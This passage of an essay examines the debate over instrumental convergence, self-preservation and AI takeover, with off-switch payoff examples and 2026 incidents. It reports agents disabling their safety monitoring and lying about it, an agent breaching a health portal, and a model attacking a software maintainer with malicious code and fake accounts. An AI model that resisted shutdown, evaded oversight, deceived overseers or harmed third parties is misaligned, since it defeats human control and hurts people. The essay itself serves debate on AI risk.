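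Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, replied that nobody would be stupid enough to build such a robot without safeguards. A penalty of 0.05 points for pressing the button would solve the problem as stated, since pressing would then earn only 0.95. But if the chance of a switch-off rose to 10%, leaving the person alone would earn 0.90, and the robot would press the button. A penalty of more than 1 point would stop it from pressing the button however likely a switch-off was, but it could still lock the door if nobody had thought to penalise that.

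The neuroscientist Tony Zador, who wrote the article "Don't Fear the Terminator" with LeCun, objected that killing people is rarely the best plan. It invites retaliation, and an all-powerful robot could instead put a force field around its off switch. This is a reasonable objection to the more lurid stories, but Russell replied that a machine nobody can switch off is one of the things he is trying to prevent.

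Russell's solution is a machine that is unsure what people want. Suppose the robot assigns a 90% chance that fetching the coffee is worth 1 point to the person, and a 10% chance that it would do harm and be worth minus 5 points. The person knows which is true and will switch the robot off if fetching the coffee would do harm.

| Robot's choice | Average value |
|---|---|
| Disable the person and fetch the coffee | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4 |
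| Leave the person free to switch it off | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 |

Now the robot does better by leaving the off switch alone. So Pinker is right that intelligence does not have to bring self-preservation with it. But this result depends on a particular design, which has its own problems. Russell admits, for example, that such a machine might change what people want instead of learning it.

### Phones, bees and misread instructions

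Pinker and Russell debated the issue in the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits, and Possible Existential Threat of AI* (2020). Pinker called the argument from self-preservation fallacious. He pointed out that his iPhone does nothing to stop him from dropping it into a toilet, and that a bee dies when it stings.

The phone is a poor counterexample because it does not make plans. The bee is a better one because it shows that an animal can pursue a goal at the cost of its own life. But a bee that dies defending its colony is still dangerous to whoever threatens the colony. Similarly, an AI agent that did nothing to prevent its own deletion could still be hard to stop if it first arranged for another copy to finish its task.

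Pinker also argues that the usual disaster stories are self-refuting. In one, people ask an AI to control the water level behind a dam, and it floods a town. In his 2019 essay, he objected that such stories assume that designers brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine would be foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it, and that a machine clever enough to rewire brains would be too stupid to understand a simple request. Pinker considers working out what a speaker means to be part of intelligence.

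The point about understanding is probably right. Today's language models usually recognize that someone who asks for a steady water level does not want a flood. But a machine could understand a request without being motivated to carry it out as intended, just as a con artist may understand exactly what a victim wants without intending to provide it. Pinker insists that goals are separate from intelligence, so he cannot count on intelligence to supply the right ones. Russell complained in the debate that Pinker was using "intelligent" to mean behaving as people would wish.

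Pinker's case is stronger when he says that real machines don't have just one goal. A car must go fast, but engineers also give it brakes, a muffler and a catalytic converter. Russell answered that several goals still add up to one ranking of possible futures, and that any list of what people care about will leave something out. Nobody would think to list the colour of the sky, for instance, but many people would be upset if a machine turned it orange. If changing something left off the list improves the listed items even slightly, a system that optimises hard will tend to push that change to an extreme.

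LeCun answered that people can correct an objective when it causes trouble, and noted that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell took the same case as proof that a company had put the wrong objective into a system used by billions of people. Both are right about Facebook. But Facebook could make the correction because its software had no means of resisting, and instrumental convergence concerns systems that would resist correction.

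### Is there time to add safeguards?

In 2015 Pinker expected engineers to make AI safe with the same common sense they apply to table saws and space heaters. He wrote that progress was slow enough to leave plenty of time to learn from each small step, with "humans wielding the screwdriver at every stage".

His view of the danger here depends on his view of the explosion. If each generation of AI took years, people could find most faults in one before building the next. If generations arrived every few weeks and AI did most of the work, people would have to trust systems they had barely examined. Even long testing can miss a fault. Russell gave the example of Intel's Pentium chip, which went on sale with an error in its arithmetic after passing billions of test calculations.

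Pinker replied that whatever makes it hard to foresee every failure of a powerful system, such as the unpredictability of human reactions, would also make it hard for the system to foresee everything people might do to stop it. This is a serious difficulty for any takeover plan that has to succeed at the first attempt, but less so for a system that can try many times without anyone noticing.

Pinker has since become less confident about developers. According to ITHome, he conceded in September 2026 that he had not expected AI companies to release products so recklessly. He now counts poorly constrained agents among the serious risks, along with bioterrorism and cyberattacks, and wants independent oversight and human control. This weakens his earlier claim that no one would be foolish enough to deploy a dangerous system. But in his letter to Scott Alexander, Pinker still called most of the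 doom scenarios "preposterous".

Pinker's November essay begins with a passage from *AI 2027* in which an AI kills nearly everyone because people have become "too much of an impediment". He notes that Alexander puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity at between one in five and one in three. The AI in the passage removes people as obstacles, without enjoying power or hating its makers. This is instrumental convergence, and the claim that dominance comes from evolution does not answer it.

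According to Robbins's (2026) satirical review, *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, Pinker thinks that AI's dependence on chips and electricity made by people is a safeguard against an apocalypse, while Alexander expects people to hand over the power.

A machine that depends on people to run its power stations would soon stop working if it killed them, so instrumental convergence itself gives it a reason to keep them alive. That reason lasts only until machines can run the power stations and chip factories without help. In the *AI 2027* passage, the AI covers the prairies with factories and solar panels before it attacks. The dependence also protects people only from extinction, because an agent can steal data or damage a hospital's computers without putting its own electricity at risk.

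### What AI agents did in 2026

Until recently, both sides had to argue from thought experiments. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. In June, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026).

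In 2015, Pinker asked why an AI system would ever want to disable its safeguards. On 20 October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing it. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that the company thought the behavior might be harmless over-persistence, but had no satisfying explanation.

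The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in July. During a test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted. It later replayed the scenario and reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Yet when asked separately, the model often answered that such an attack would be harmful.

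These incidents count against the idea that a machine must want to dominate before it does harm. The agents broke into systems or deceived people without anyone having given them an alpha male's psychology. The institute's replay is also some evidence against Pinker's claim about misread instructions. The model could identify the attack as harmful and still carry it out, so a lack of understanding was probably not the main problem.

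But these incidents are weak evidence for a general pursuit of power. If agents pursued power generally, we would expect them to gather money, access or computing power well beyond what their tasks required, across many unrelated tasks. Breaking into one portal or attacking one project is much narrower misconduct. The weakened monitoring comes closest, because instrumental convergence predicts that agents will avoid oversight. Still, an agent may weaken monitoring only to finish its task, as an employee may switch off a noisy alarm to finish a job.

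The cases are also a selected sample, since OpenAI published them because something went wrong. Nineteen cases mean little unless we know how many tasks its agents completed normally. In the British test, the model had internet access and its cyber safeguards were off. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, which is encouraging, but their output also more often included statements that they were being tested, so they might behave differently when nothing indicates a test.

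In *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026), Kaplan discusses the rogue-agent incidents, and, as the title suggests, they have not persuaded him that the doomers are right. Russell himself did not think in 2020 that destruction by superintelligent AI was particularly plausible. He expected early warnings, followed by strict limits on further development if nobody could solve the problem. The 2026 incidents could be such warnings.

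### How likely is power-seeking?

Arepo (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent* that the concept is too vague to have made any real predictions, and criticises its use to explain an attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Shapira, in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*, lists two investigations of that attack, one by METR and one co-written by Palisade Research. The vagueness is a real problem because if any misbehaviour counts as seeking resources, and good behaviour counts as waiting for a better moment, no observation could count against the theory. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make the related complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that people who predict catastrophe offer no standard argument for critics to answer.

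The researcher Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout in *review of debate on instrumental convergence*, thinks Russell and LeCun should have argued about how likely it is that seeking power is the best plan, given the real world and the kinds of goal an AI might have. If the worry is about training, he thinks the question is how likely a system is to learn to seek power.

Suppose a system can either accept being switched off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If its goal is equally likely to favour any of the four, staying on is best in three cases out of four. If staying on offers 99 outcomes, it is best in 99 cases out of 100. In this sense, the same means can serve very different goals. But developers do not pick goals at random. They train systems to accept correction, which lowers the proportion by an amount nobody knows.

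A trained network also may not find the best plan, or follow it. LeCun argued that instrumental goals are much weaker drives than built-in ones, and asked why orangutans, which are intelligent but not very social, don't try to dominate. Orangutans may not plan far enough ahead for power to be much use to them. Today's AI agents don't plan very far ahead either, and still fail at many research tasks that take a few hours. If that is why they have not sought power more generally, giving them longer tasks would make power-seeking more common. But longer tasks alone should make little difference if the reason is that training has not given them a tendency to seek power.
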